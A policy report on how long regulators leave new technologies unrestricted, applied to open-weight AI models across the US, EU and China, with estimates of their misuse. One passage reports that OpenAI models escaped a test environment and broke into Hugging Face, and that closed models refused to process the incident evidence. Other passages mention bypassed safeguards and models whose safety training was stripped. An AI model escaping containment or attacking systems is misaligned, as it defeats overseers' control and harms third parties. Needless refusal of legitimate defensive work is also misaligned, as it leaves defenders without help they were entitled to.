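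Several cases in this report are consistent with a search for a different authority. The FAA oversaw drones for years, but the FCC closed the market to new foreign models. The entertainment industry failed to get its bill through Congress but won in the Supreme Court. The SEC was the main American regulator of cryptocurrency, but the Treasury's sanctions office banned Tornado Cash. Someone who watches only the usual regulator will therefore often miss the action that ends a window.

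### Focusing events

Kingdon also noticed that a calamity can push a problem onto the agenda, and Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) turned this into a testable theory. The public learns of such a "focusing event" at about the same time as officials do, so officials have no time to play it down. The book compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Its main finding, as summarised in Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland*, is that heavier news coverage and greater damage go with more attention to the problems the disaster revealed.

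Lecture slides by Birkland add two more influences: who mobilises to talk about the event and what they think of existing policy. The model fits earthquakes better than hurricanes, because earthquakes have more politics around them. Events also compete for the government's attention. In a later article, Birkland blamed some of the failures after Hurricane Katrina on the attacks of September 2001, which had shifted that attention away from natural hazards.

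More attention is not the same as a new law, however, and three large studies have measured the difference.

Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019), in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, collected 20,409 gun bills and 3,199 gun laws from all 50 American states between 1990 and 2014. They compared states that had just had one of 169 mass shootings with states that had not. A shooting raised the number of gun bills in the following year by about 15%, or 2.4 bills in an average state. Each death in a mass shooting had roughly as much effect on bills as 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides, though that estimate is imprecise. Laws that tightened gun control did not increase significantly, but laws that loosened it rose by 115% in states with Republican legislatures.

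The study could classify only 37% of the laws as tightening or loosening, mostly because readers of the summaries disagreed, and its design can't detect a national response. But the main lesson is surely right. Whoever holds power uses a shocking event to do what they already wanted.

*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared the disasters that 85 countries suffered in 2007–2011 with how much each country's disaster policy improved by 2011–2015. About 74% of the countries improved, but those with more or worse disasters than usual did not improve more, and the correlation was weak and slightly negative. Japan reported no change after the 2011 tsunami and the Fukushima accident. A real weakness of the study is that governments scored their own policies, and a well-prepared country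 like Japan may have had little room to improve. Still, if three-quarters of countries improve their policies anyway, many new rules will follow a disaster by coincidence.

The evidence from business fits the theory better. Hail, Tahoun and Wang (2018), in *Corporate Scandals and Regulation*, searched newspapers and legal records for 26 countries between 1800 and 2015 and found 2,244 corporate scandals and 1,081 new regulations. Overall, a new regulation was more likely if there had been scandals in the previous three years, and the link was significant in 14 of the 26 countries individually. But new regulation also tended to precede scandals, perhaps because a rule turns dubious conduct into a recognised offence. Scandals no longer tended to precede regulation after the early 1970s, when both became so frequent that it is hard to tell which rule was a response to which scandal.

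Culpepper and Lee think a scandal leads to policy change when voters know that they don't understand the subject, but not when voters have already made up their minds. They count the collapse of FTX among the scandals that failed to change policy. In a survey soon afterwards, 31% of Democrats and 14% of Republicans blamed a lack of regulation. The reviewer in Prospect points out that their best examples of success are all at least ten years old, and suspects that news audiences have since become so divided that people are less likely to interpret any scandal the same way.

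### Seven things to look for

The theories and the cases together suggest seven conditions that a forecaster could check before the outcome is known.

1. Victims: particular people or firms have visibly suffered from the technology, in any country.
2. Organised losers: a group outside government loses money to the technology, or to rivals who use it carelessly, and is organised enough to complain.
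3. A choke point: most use passes through a few companies or places.
4. Existing power: some authority could close the window without a new law.
5. A rival supplier: most of the supply comes from a country that the government regards as a rival.
6. Defenders: an industry or body of users is able to lobby, vote or sue against a restriction, and willing to.
7. A draft: somebody has already written a remedy that an authority could adopt.

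The sixth should lengthen a window, and the rest should shorten it. Gallagher and colleagues offer some support for the third and sixth. They asked whether the United States could feasibly control five emerging technologies and whether it would want to. Only hypersonic weapons technology met both conditions, and only if the aim was to stop more countries from getting it. Computer vision had spread too widely to control. Controls on quantum sensing might work for a time, but they would sacrifice more civilian benefits than most interested parties would accept.

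The table scores ten windows separately because a single score for "drones" or "cryptocurrency" would hide the differences within each. The scores describe conditions when the window closed or, for open windows, in December 2026.

| Window | Years | Victims | Organised losers | Choke point | Existing power | Rival supplier | Defenders | Draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Napster | 2.1, closed | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
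| Apple's protected backups, new UK users | 2.1, closed | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Tornado Cash | 3.0, closed, later reopened | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Cryptocurrency business in China | 12.7, closed | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| New foreign-made drones | 13.0, closed | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Hobby flying with camera drones | at least 13.9 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
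| Owning bitcoin in the US | at least 17.9 | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| DNA for privately funded US buyers | about 20 so far | no | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| BitTorrent | at least 25.4 | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Strong encryption in the US | at least 35.5 | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes |

Some of these scores are debatable. Drones get a "yes" for victims because of the passengers stranded at Gatwick, although the police never found a drone. Encryption gets a "yes" because of the abused children whom the EU's scanning plan is meant to protect. The organised losers in DNA synthesis are the companies that pay for screening and lose orders to those that don't. Napster had millions of users but hardly anybody who would lobby for it. A determined president might find an emergency power to ban bitcoin, which would change bitcoin's "no" to a "yes".

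Nine of the ten windows had victims, so their presence is almost no help in forecasting. Drafts were nearly as common, appearing in all five closed windows and three of the open ones, and drafting a bill takes little effort. Organised losers do not distinguish closed windows from open ones either, though they do seem to speed up the first move. The record companies sued Napster within six months, whereas the first American tightening took 3.0 years for camera drones and 4.2 for bitcoin. A rival supplier appears only in the two drone rows, one closed and one open, so it can't explain much in general, but it probably explains why the FCC's ban covered new imports and left hobbyists alone.

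Existing power is the predictor that best separates closed windows from open ones. In all five closed windows, an authority could act under powers it already held, which is true of only one of the five open windows. If existing power had nothing to do with the outcome, a pattern this strong would turn up by chance in 5 of 210 arrangements, or 2.4% of the time. With seven predictors, though, the chance that one of them would look this good by luck could be as high as 17%. The scorer also knew the outcomes, and it is easier to see that an agency had a power after it has used it. Few people before 2025 would have listed the FCC as the agency most likely to close the drone market.

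A regulator's power works together with a choke point, and all four windows that had both have closed. Tornado Cash had no choke point, and a court overturned the ban on it. Hobby flying is under a regulator's authority but has no choke point, because no single company handles every flight, and its window is still open.

Scope separates the quick closings (two to three years) from the slow ones (about thirteen), which none of the seven predictors does. The quick closings each affected one product, and the slow ones each affected a whole national market. The length of a window also depends on when the count starts. Copyright law, British surveillance law and American sanctions law all predated the products they were used against, while the FCC's list of banned equipment dates only from March 2021. Four of the five closings, all but China's, came within five years of the day when an authority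 had both the technology in front of it and the power to act.

### Why windows close in pieces

Authorities rarely ban a whole technology at once, partly because their existing powers are narrow. The FCC can refuse to authorise new radio equipment but can't control who flies drones. A research agency can attach conditions to its own grants but not to a private company's spending. Restrictions therefore depend on which statutes are available, and may have little to do with where the misuse occurs.

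Partial steps also meet less resistance. The FCC let owners keep their drones, and Britain's order to Apple has so far denied the feature to new users but not existing ones. People who would have bought next year's model don't know it yet, so they don't organise. Once in force, a partial step gives officials information they lacked, such as how many drones there are or how many DNA orders look suspicious, which makes a second step easier to justify.

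But a window can stay open for years after the first tightening. Ten years passed between drone registration and the ban on new foreign models. American bitcoin exchanges have had to register since 2013, and owning bitcoin is still legal. More adjustment usually follows a first step. Peters and Hogwood found that, in commerce, replacements of existing bodies rose from 38% of all organisational changes in the 1930s, when the New Deal was creating new ones, to 76% in the 1940s.

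Reopening is rare in the history of corporate rules, where Hail and colleagues found only 13 clear cases of deregulation against 1,081 regulations. Reopening is much more common among the technologies here, seemingly because agencies relied on existing powers. Courts threw out the registration of hobby drones, the sanctions on Tornado Cash and the FDA's rule on laboratory tests, each time because the agency had gone beyond its statute. An agency that acts without waiting for Congress can close a window sooner, but it is also more likely to lose in court if someone sues.

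Congress can end a window or reopen one, and it ended one when it restored drone registration. Elections can also reopen a window, as they did for cryptocurrency exchanges in 2025. So can demand from paying customers, which did the most to loosen export controls on encryption.

### Does it take a disaster?

The five closings in the table don't support the belief, held by many people who work on regulation, that governments act only after a catastrophe. Only the sanctions on Tornado Cash came shortly after a sudden, widely reported harm. Five months earlier, in March 2022, North Korean hackers had carried out one of the largest cryptocurrency thefts on record. The record companies sued over lost sales. Britain gave Apple its order in secret, so public outrage can't have forced it. China's ban and the American restriction on foreign drones each followed years of official worry rather than any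 particular disaster.

Most of the disasters that did happen did not end a window. The Gatwick drone sightings led to a wider no-fly zone, and the FTX collapse led to lawsuits that the next administration dropped. The Salt Typhoon break-ins had the opposite effect, leading American officials to recommend encryption, much as shootings led some legislatures to loosen gun laws. Such an event can bring forward a restriction that an authority was already able and inclined to impose, but it doesn't create the ability or the inclination.

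This evidence has a serious gap because none of the ten technologies has clearly caused a large number of deaths in a single event. The table therefore can't show how a government would respond to one. Luca and colleagues found a significant rise in laws tightening gun control, under both parties, after shootings that killed ten or more people. But they had only 11 cases, counting each combination of state and year once.

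## Establishing which rules apply to open AI models now

In the United States, the European Union and China, ordinary people can still lawfully download open-weight models. The EU has imposed some duties on developers, and China has drafted export controls that could become a licensing requirement. American officials have issued advice and threats, and in June 2026 they forced a company to switch off two closed models. No federal act restricts open models yet.

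### Two candidate openings

Early March 2023 is the best opening date for open-weight models in general. In February 2023 Meta offered its Llama family of models to researchers who applied, and about a week later somebody posted the files on a public forum, so anyone with a good computer could run them. The weights of GPT-2, a much weaker OpenAI text generator, have been public since November 2019, but it could do little more than continue a paragraph. Counting from that date would repeat the mistake of counting drones from the model aircraft of 1981.

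The other possible start date is 20 January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at reasoning. That date suits a narrower scope that covers only open models near the frontier. It would be too late for Chinese open models as a whole, because Alibaba had published weights in 2023. By 5 December 2026 the window had lasted 3.8 years from the Llama leak and 1.9 years from R1.

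### Washington before 2026

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study models with "widely available weights". More than 330 companies, groups and individuals sent comments, according to the lawyers Meyer and Tsang in *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill*. On 30 July 2024 the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which ran the study, recommended collecting evidence before restricting any models, and left open the option of restricting some later. It weighed the benefits of open models against their marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds beyond what closed models and older tools already make possible. The recommendation was only advice, so it doesn't count as a tightening of the rules.

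Biden's order imposed one binding duty, which required companies to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. As of April 2024, no publicly known model had used more than half that many. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the duty probably never applied to an open model.

California came closer in August 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have made developers of the largest models guard against "unsafe post-training modifications" and keep the ability to shut a model down. The shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control, but Meyer and Tsang doubted anyone could say what adequate protection against modification means for a model published so that others can modify it. The governor vetoed the bill that September. A milder law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires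 developers of the largest models to report serious safety incidents, and the richest of them must also publish their safety plans. It covers open and closed models alike, so it counts as a tightening, though only for one state and a handful of companies.

The first federal rule to control weights as such came in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. It exempted published weights and any closed model weaker than the best published one, so each stronger open release would have narrowed what the rule covered. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to comply. The export rule never counted under the dating rule. Still, the officials who wrote it thought weights dangerous enough to license and exempted published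 ones anyway. American export law generally exempts software and technology that are already freely available.

### The June directive

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*, security agencies were to design a classified test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

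Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement by letter on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It told Anthropic to stop any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using them. Anthropic could not reliably tell its users' nationalities, so it switched off both models for everybody. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, reports that the government acted after another company said it had bypassed Mythos's safeguards. Anthropic called this a narrow misunderstanding. The shutdown seems to have been brief, since by late July ComplexDiscovery described Fable 5 as available through Anthropic's own interface.

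Both models were closed, so the directive did not affect the window for open ones. But it showed that Commerce can close off a model overnight without a new law or a public consultation. Hoefer thinks the important question is which test officials will apply. They could control only models that give an adversary something unavailable elsewhere. Most open models would then escape control because similar ones are already public, and only one that set a new capability record would be at risk. Or officials could control any model with a sensitive capability, which would cover nearly every strong model. Hoefer suspects that agencies will drift towards the second test because it is easier to administer.

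The letter worked because Anthropic could cut off access to its model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right choke points. For an open model made in America, that point comes before publication, while for one made in China it lies outside American territory.

### Kimi K3 and distillation

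On 16 July the Chinese startup Moonshot released Kimi K3, and on 27 July it published the weights. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis put K3 about three points behind the strongest closed model on its index, where the top score is about 60. After K3's release but before the weights came out, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused Moonshot of having "distilled Anthropic's Fable" in a covert operation. He also alleged that it had used restricted Nvidia chips through Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for Chinese companies whose distillation amounts to theft.

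Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, saves the answers, often with the reasoning behind them, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It doesn't need the stronger model's weights. At a hypothetical price of $25 per million tokens (word fragments), a million answers of 5,000 tokens each would cost $125,000, far less than training a large model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that distillation therefore lets Chinese companies partly evade American chip restrictions. He thinks it can bring them within a few months of the American frontier but not past it.

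Companies also routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. In their July letter, Nvidia and its allies defend the technique but concede that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern. The dispute is over permission and scale. In their November report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party cite federal findings that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest American models' answers.

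The distillation claim against K3 is less settled. A Moonshot executive denied the accusation and credited the company's own design. Some researchers told CNN that too little time had passed between Fable 5's public release and K3's completion for distillation on the alleged scale. Account records and access logs could settle the dispute, but the people who hold them are mostly the accusers.

A distillation charge matters for dating the forbearance window because it concerns how a company made its model, so a government could punish Moonshot without showing that anybody had misused K3. Similarly, the ban on foreign-made drones didn't depend on a count of smugglers. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, advocates of open models fear that treating distillation as theft would in practice restrict independently developed open models.

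### What followed the threats

Officials' actions have so far been much milder than their statements. In August the administration finished its guidelines for reviewing new frontier models. According to Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, the review is voluntary, American open-weight models are reportedly exempt, and the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers complained of an "ad-hoc" strategy.

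Adding a Chinese AI laboratory to the Entity List would probably not stop Americans from using its models. The list is the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations to which Americans may not export controlled goods without a licence. ComplexDiscovery explains that a listing mainly restricts what Americans send to the company, while financial sanctions could restrict dealings with it in general. ChinaTechNews's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), retelling an Axios story, reports that the department considered listing several Chinese AI laboratories in 2025, and that this would effectively block American access to their technology. But Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, has kept publishing weights that Americans download since Commerce listed it in January 2025. The House committees complain that a Zhipu model is the most capable open model at hacking that the government's standards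 institute has identified.

By late November officials had still taken no action against Moonshot. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a milder idea under discussion at the Treasury and the White House: requiring companies to announce on their websites that they use Chinese models. Airbnb, for instance, uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service. The plan is meant to discourage such use without restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing. A binding rule would be the first federal tightening, and it would apply to companies that use models rather than to their developers.

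Congress has several bills, none of them close to a ban:

- H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, targets foreign adversaries who extract features of closed American models. A committee voted to send it to the full House in April, and Congress Docket's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) lists nothing after that.
- H.R. 8094 would require developers to disclose information about their models. Fully open-source models would be exempt, according to LegisLetter's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026). Many open-weight developers keep their training data private, so it isn't clear how many would qualify.
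- The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would have the Commerce Department promote American open models. It passed a House subcommittee on 1 September, as the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, its sponsor, announced.

All of these lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

The House committees' report of 20 November is the most detailed plan for restricting Chinese models. Its 12 recommendations include an American open-weight programme, a standard for tracing where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The committees would also ban Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. None of these recommendations is binding yet. Even if Congress adopted both bans, a shop or a student could still use a Chinese model such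 as Kimi.

The committees do not oppose open weights as such. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that they concede the United States lacks an open model that competes on price and performance, and that they want American developers to have access to federal computing. In effect, Washington is adding support for American open models while looking for an acceptable restriction on Chinese ones.

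### The European Union

The EU was the first to tighten its rules. Since 2 August 2025, its AI Act has placed four basic duties on anyone who supplies a general-purpose model in the EU: keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Suppliers of models released before that date have until August 2027 to comply. Under the dating rule, the tightening came 2.4 years after the Llama leak.

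Developers who publish their weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties. They lose that exemption if the model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the model secure.

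The threshold is low enough to catch the models that matter most. A common rule of thumb is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, published in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took roughly 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, more than three times the limit. Newer designs use only some of their parameters at a time, which lowers the figure, so the best open models may not all exceed the limit. Which rules apply also depends on whether the licence counts as free and open-source. Kimi K3's may not, because it makes large resellers sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, whereas Zhipu's GLM-5.2 has the very permissive MIT licence.

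Forbearance continues in Europe despite these duties, because a developer needs no permission to publish a model. But since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties with fines, and in serious cases it can require a supplier to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

### China

China has regulated chatbots closely since August 2023, when rules on content and security took effect for companies offering them to the Chinese public. It has restricted the publication of model weights much less. Webster reasons that the government could stop a release by legal or other means, so it judged the risk acceptable when it allowed the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

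President Xi Jinping's speech of 17 July called for both openness and control, but it did not commit China to open weights. Webster points out that its phrase "open source and openness" comes from a 2017 plan that predates large language models. He doubts that fear of dissidents will end China's open releases, since the state already watches its internet closely. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is more likely to end them.

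On 16 October China's Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites or apps. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. New open-source exports would still need a licence, though the procedure would be simplified. If officials could refuse that licence, the final rule would count as a closing for the listed technologies, but the draft itself does not. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect, which may already be a tightening for some developers.

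| Scope | Opening | First tightening | Length by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, all open models | March 2023, Llama leak | none federal; January 2026 in California | at least 3.8 years |
| United States, open models near the frontier | January 2025, DeepSeek R1 | none federal; January 2026 in California | at least 1.9 years |
| European Union, all open models | March 2023, Llama leak | August 2025, AI Act duties | at least 3.8 years |
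| China, publishing weights | March 2023, Llama leak | possibly October 2026, interim registration | at least 3.8 years |

### Who wants what

The open letter of 24 July grew from 25 signatories to more than 250. OpenAI, Google and Amazon joined late, as did DoorDash, one of the companies that the House committees were investigating over Chinese models. Nvidia and the other signatories argue on economic grounds that open models are cheaper, increase competition and let customers control their own data. They also argue on security grounds that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. An incident that month supported the security argument. Several OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Hugging Face used a Chinese open model to help contain the attack because leading American closed models refused to process the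 evidence.

Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He argued that stopping American businesses from using them would do nothing about cyberattacks or bioweapons, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He proposed tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He rejected the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that in biology an attacker with a good model might work quickly while a vaccine takes years.

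The two sides are closer than the publicity suggested, since both oppose a blanket ban and want targeted action on unlawful distillation. They disagree about testing before release. Amodei doesn't say what would happen to a model that failed. If its developer could still release it, mandatory testing would tighten the rules. If not, testing would work as a licence, and under the dating rule it would end the period of forbearance for the most capable open models. The test would also be harder for open developers to pass, because a sensible examiner would test their models with the refusals removed.

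Critics see self-interest in this. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned of "regulatory capture", in which rules written for safety protect the largest companies from competitors. The charge has some merit, because Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models. But Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that a company's business model helps predict its position on either side. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to anyone who runs a model. Nearly 200 startups that use Chinese models because the models are cheap also wrote to Trump in July to oppose a ban on them. On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance was still asking lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, according to Dille's *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026).

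The lawmakers who want curbs worry mostly that American companies will build on cheap Chinese models and then find them hard to replace when the terms change. CNAS (2026) adds that wide use would give Beijing leverage and spread its censorship and security flaws, even without an order from Beijing. CNAS would judge Chinese models by what they can do, regardless of how far they trail American ones. This approach resembles the broader of Hoefer's two tests.

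### Are weights speech?

If publishing weights is speech, the First Amendment limits what American officials can do about it. No court has settled whether it is. The nearest precedents concern source code. In Bernstein's encryption case, an appeals court ruled that code was speech but later withdrew the ruling. In 2001 another appeals court held that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order forbidding its publication because the order was aimed at what the program did.

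Weights are a harder case than source code because no person writes them and nobody reads billions of numbers the way a programmer reads code. But researchers do study weights to learn how models work, and developers shape them through their choices about data and training. Courts might well decide that publishing weights is partly expression and partly the supply of a tool. They would then probably uphold a rule that served an important purpose and restricted no more speech than necessary.

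Requiring a licence to publish is the riskiest design, because the judges in Bernstein's case objected to a permission requirement. Vagle (2026) concludes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that a licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way.

Chinese developers abroad have no First Amendment rights of their own, but Americans have some right to receive what foreigners publish. The Supreme Court still upheld the law against TikTok's Chinese ownership in January 2025, largely because the app collected Americans' data. That reasoning would also apply to a chatbot that runs on servers in China, but it fits poorly with a model that an American company runs on its own machines, since the model sends no data back to the developer.

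### What a ban could reach

The government can most easily control its own purchases. It could forbid agencies and contractors to use Chinese models. Such a rule seems necessary, since Reuters found in September that a federal website was using a model from Alibaba.

The government could also regulate hosting companies, since most businesses don't run large models themselves. Airbnb told Reuters that its Chinese models run "only through approved US-based service providers", and a rule binding a few dozen such providers would cut off most commercial use. Large models are expensive to run without a host. Kimi K3's files come to about 1.56 terabytes, which a home connection of 100 megabits a second could download in about a day and a half, but running a model of that kind at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of equipment. Smaller open models can run on a laptop without a host,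 so the rule wouldn't reach that use.

To act against hosts and business users, the US government would most likely use its power to restrict technology from foreign adversaries. The Commerce Department used it in 2024 to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. The power rests on an emergency law that does not let the president block "informational materials", and in 2020 judges relied on that exception to halt Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. A court would have to decide whether model weights fall under the exception, as a book would, or are more like antivirus software.

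A ban could not retrieve copies that people already have, or stop foreigners from using and sharing them. It would do little about criminals, who can download from a site abroad. Officials would also have trouble deciding how much retraining a Chinese model needs before the ban no longer covers it. Cursor, a popular American coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, and Thomson Reuters describes its copy of Qwen as "substantially retrained".

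## Estimating how much open AI models are misused

Nobody knows what share of open-weight model use is illicit, because nobody can count either the use or the misuse. The developer of a closed model receives every request and can inspect a sample, but the developer of an open-weight model learns only that someone fetched the files. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 leading open language models on Hugging Face, where a "download" is any request for a model's files. Bots and automated software tests inflate the count by fetching the same files repeatedly, while a company can download a model once and serve a million customers from that copy. What people do with a model on their own machines leaves no record that outsiders can read. *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) calls even the measurements of ordinary adoption "incredibly imprecise".

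### Hosted use

Some use of open models does leave records, because many people rent access to the models instead of running them themselves. OpenRouter passes its customers' requests to hundreds of models, open and closed. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of this traffic up to November 2025. By then, open models handled about a third of the tokens. About 52% of the open-model tokens were for roleplay, and 15% to 20% were for programming.

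The roleplay figure is a poor measure of misuse. The category includes games and interactive fiction as well as adult content, and sexual fiction about imaginary adults is lawful in most democracies. The study had no category for crime, and its classifier read at most the first 1,000 characters of about 0.25% of prompts. Those prompts came only from customers who had agreed to the sampling in return for a discount, so fraudsters could avoid it by paying full price.

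Hosted use has since grown a lot. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in one week of November 2026, about twice what the 2025 study covered in total. On Vercel's AI Gateway, a similar service, open models processed 56% of tokens in August 2026, according to Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026). *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that 44% of the year's scientific papers that relied on a single family of models used an open one.

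Lawful use is therefore large, but the share of tokens used for misuse is a poor measure of harm. If a hacker used a billion tokens (an invented figure) to break into a bank, that would be 0.0005% of one week's traffic on OpenRouter.

### Downloads and altered copies

Downloads of the models that Lambert and Brand track reached 2.04 billion by March 2026, six times the figure a year earlier. About three-quarters were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, many of which fit on a laptop. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses Hugging Face's internal records, which exclude duplicates and are more precise than the public counts but don't show what the models were used for.

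Altered copies are more informative, because an alteration can show what somebody wanted. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), Bahrad Sokhansanj examined 8,608 model repositories whose makers had weakened or removed the safety training. Sokhansanj tested 20 of the models with unsafe requests, such as for election disinformation. These models complied 80% of the time, compared with 19% for unaltered models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) estimates that Hugging Face had more than 200,000 text-generating models in July 2025, so the altered models were roughly 4% of the total. That figure measures the share of models rather than of use, and it includes models that novelists and security testers use lawfully.

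The closest evidence on private use comes from January 2026, when the security firms SentinelOne and Censys searched the internet for Ollama, a popular program for running open models. They found about 175,000 computers whose owners had left it exposed. They could read the owner's standing instructions to the model in roughly a quarter of cases, and judged that 7.5% of those instructions could enable harm. The search missed people who had secured the program, whether criminals or not, so the true share could be higher or lower.

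### Misuse that somebody caught

Companies with closed models publish some of the misuse they catch. By October 2025 OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules since it began reporting them in February 2024. The following month, Anthropic described how Chinese state hackers had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations. OpenAI also estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them. Ratios of good use to bad are rarely published, but this one covers only scams on one closed product, and OpenAI produced it itself.

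These figures don't carry over to open models. People banned by OpenAI may switch to an open model, which would raise the open share. But a serious hacker may prefer the strongest model available, which is usually closed.

Security firms and government teams sometimes name an open model in their threat reports. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team found malware that used Alibaba's Qwen to generate commands. The malware reached Qwen through Hugging Face's online service, so Hugging Face could have cut off its access. The next month the security firm ESET announced PromptLock, ransomware that ran one of OpenAI's open models locally. PromptLock turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (October 2026) described spies who used DeepSeek and another commercial model against several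 high-value targets. Investigators can identify the model only when attackers leave traces, so these reports give a minimum number of cases and no rate of misuse.

Counts of AI-generated child abuse images are larger and just as hard to interpret. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received 67,000 reports linked to generative AI in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. The vast majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found abuse images while checking data collected to train its models, so the increase is mostly due to that checking.

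The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. AI was involved in 245 of the roughly 291,000 reports it acted on in 2024, or 0.08%. The charity usually cannot tell which model made an image. But when it studied a dark-web forum in 2023, it found that offenders favoured open image generators, which run offline and whose safeguards users can remove.

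### Nudification tools

The clearest test of the ratio hypothesis within AI is the treatment of nudification tools, which make sexual images of real people without their consent. Hardly anyone has a lawful reason to use one, so the illicit share of their use must be close to 100%, though nobody has measured it.

In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such sites, which people had visited more than 200 million times in six months. The city's lawyers said the sites relied on adapted versions of open image generators. A year later the news outlet Indicator counted 85 sites that together averaged 18.5 million visitors a month. Most of them used hosting or other services from Amazon or Cloudflare.

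Other people publish models for making the images. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, University of Oxford, 2025) found nearly 35,000 downloadable variants of image models that each reproduce a particular person. Users had downloaded these variants almost 15 million times since late 2022, and 96% of the variants depicted women. Many were on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. In May 2025 the site banned variants based on real people while under pressure from payment companies.

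The best-measured misuse rate comes from a closed, general-purpose product: Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days. It estimated that about three million, or 65%, were sexualised. The group counted images of people in swimwear and underwear as sexualised, so the unlawful share was surely lower. X restricted the feature, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok for a few weeks.

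| Product | Measured share | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Nudification sites | none, but close to 100% by design | lawsuit in San Francisco, August 2024; EU ban, 2026 |
| Image-model variants of real people | none; 96% depicted women | Civitai banned them, May 2025 |
| Grok's image feature | 65% sexualised over 11 days | X restricted it, and two countries temporarily blocked Grok, January 2026 |
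| General open image generators | none | still available |

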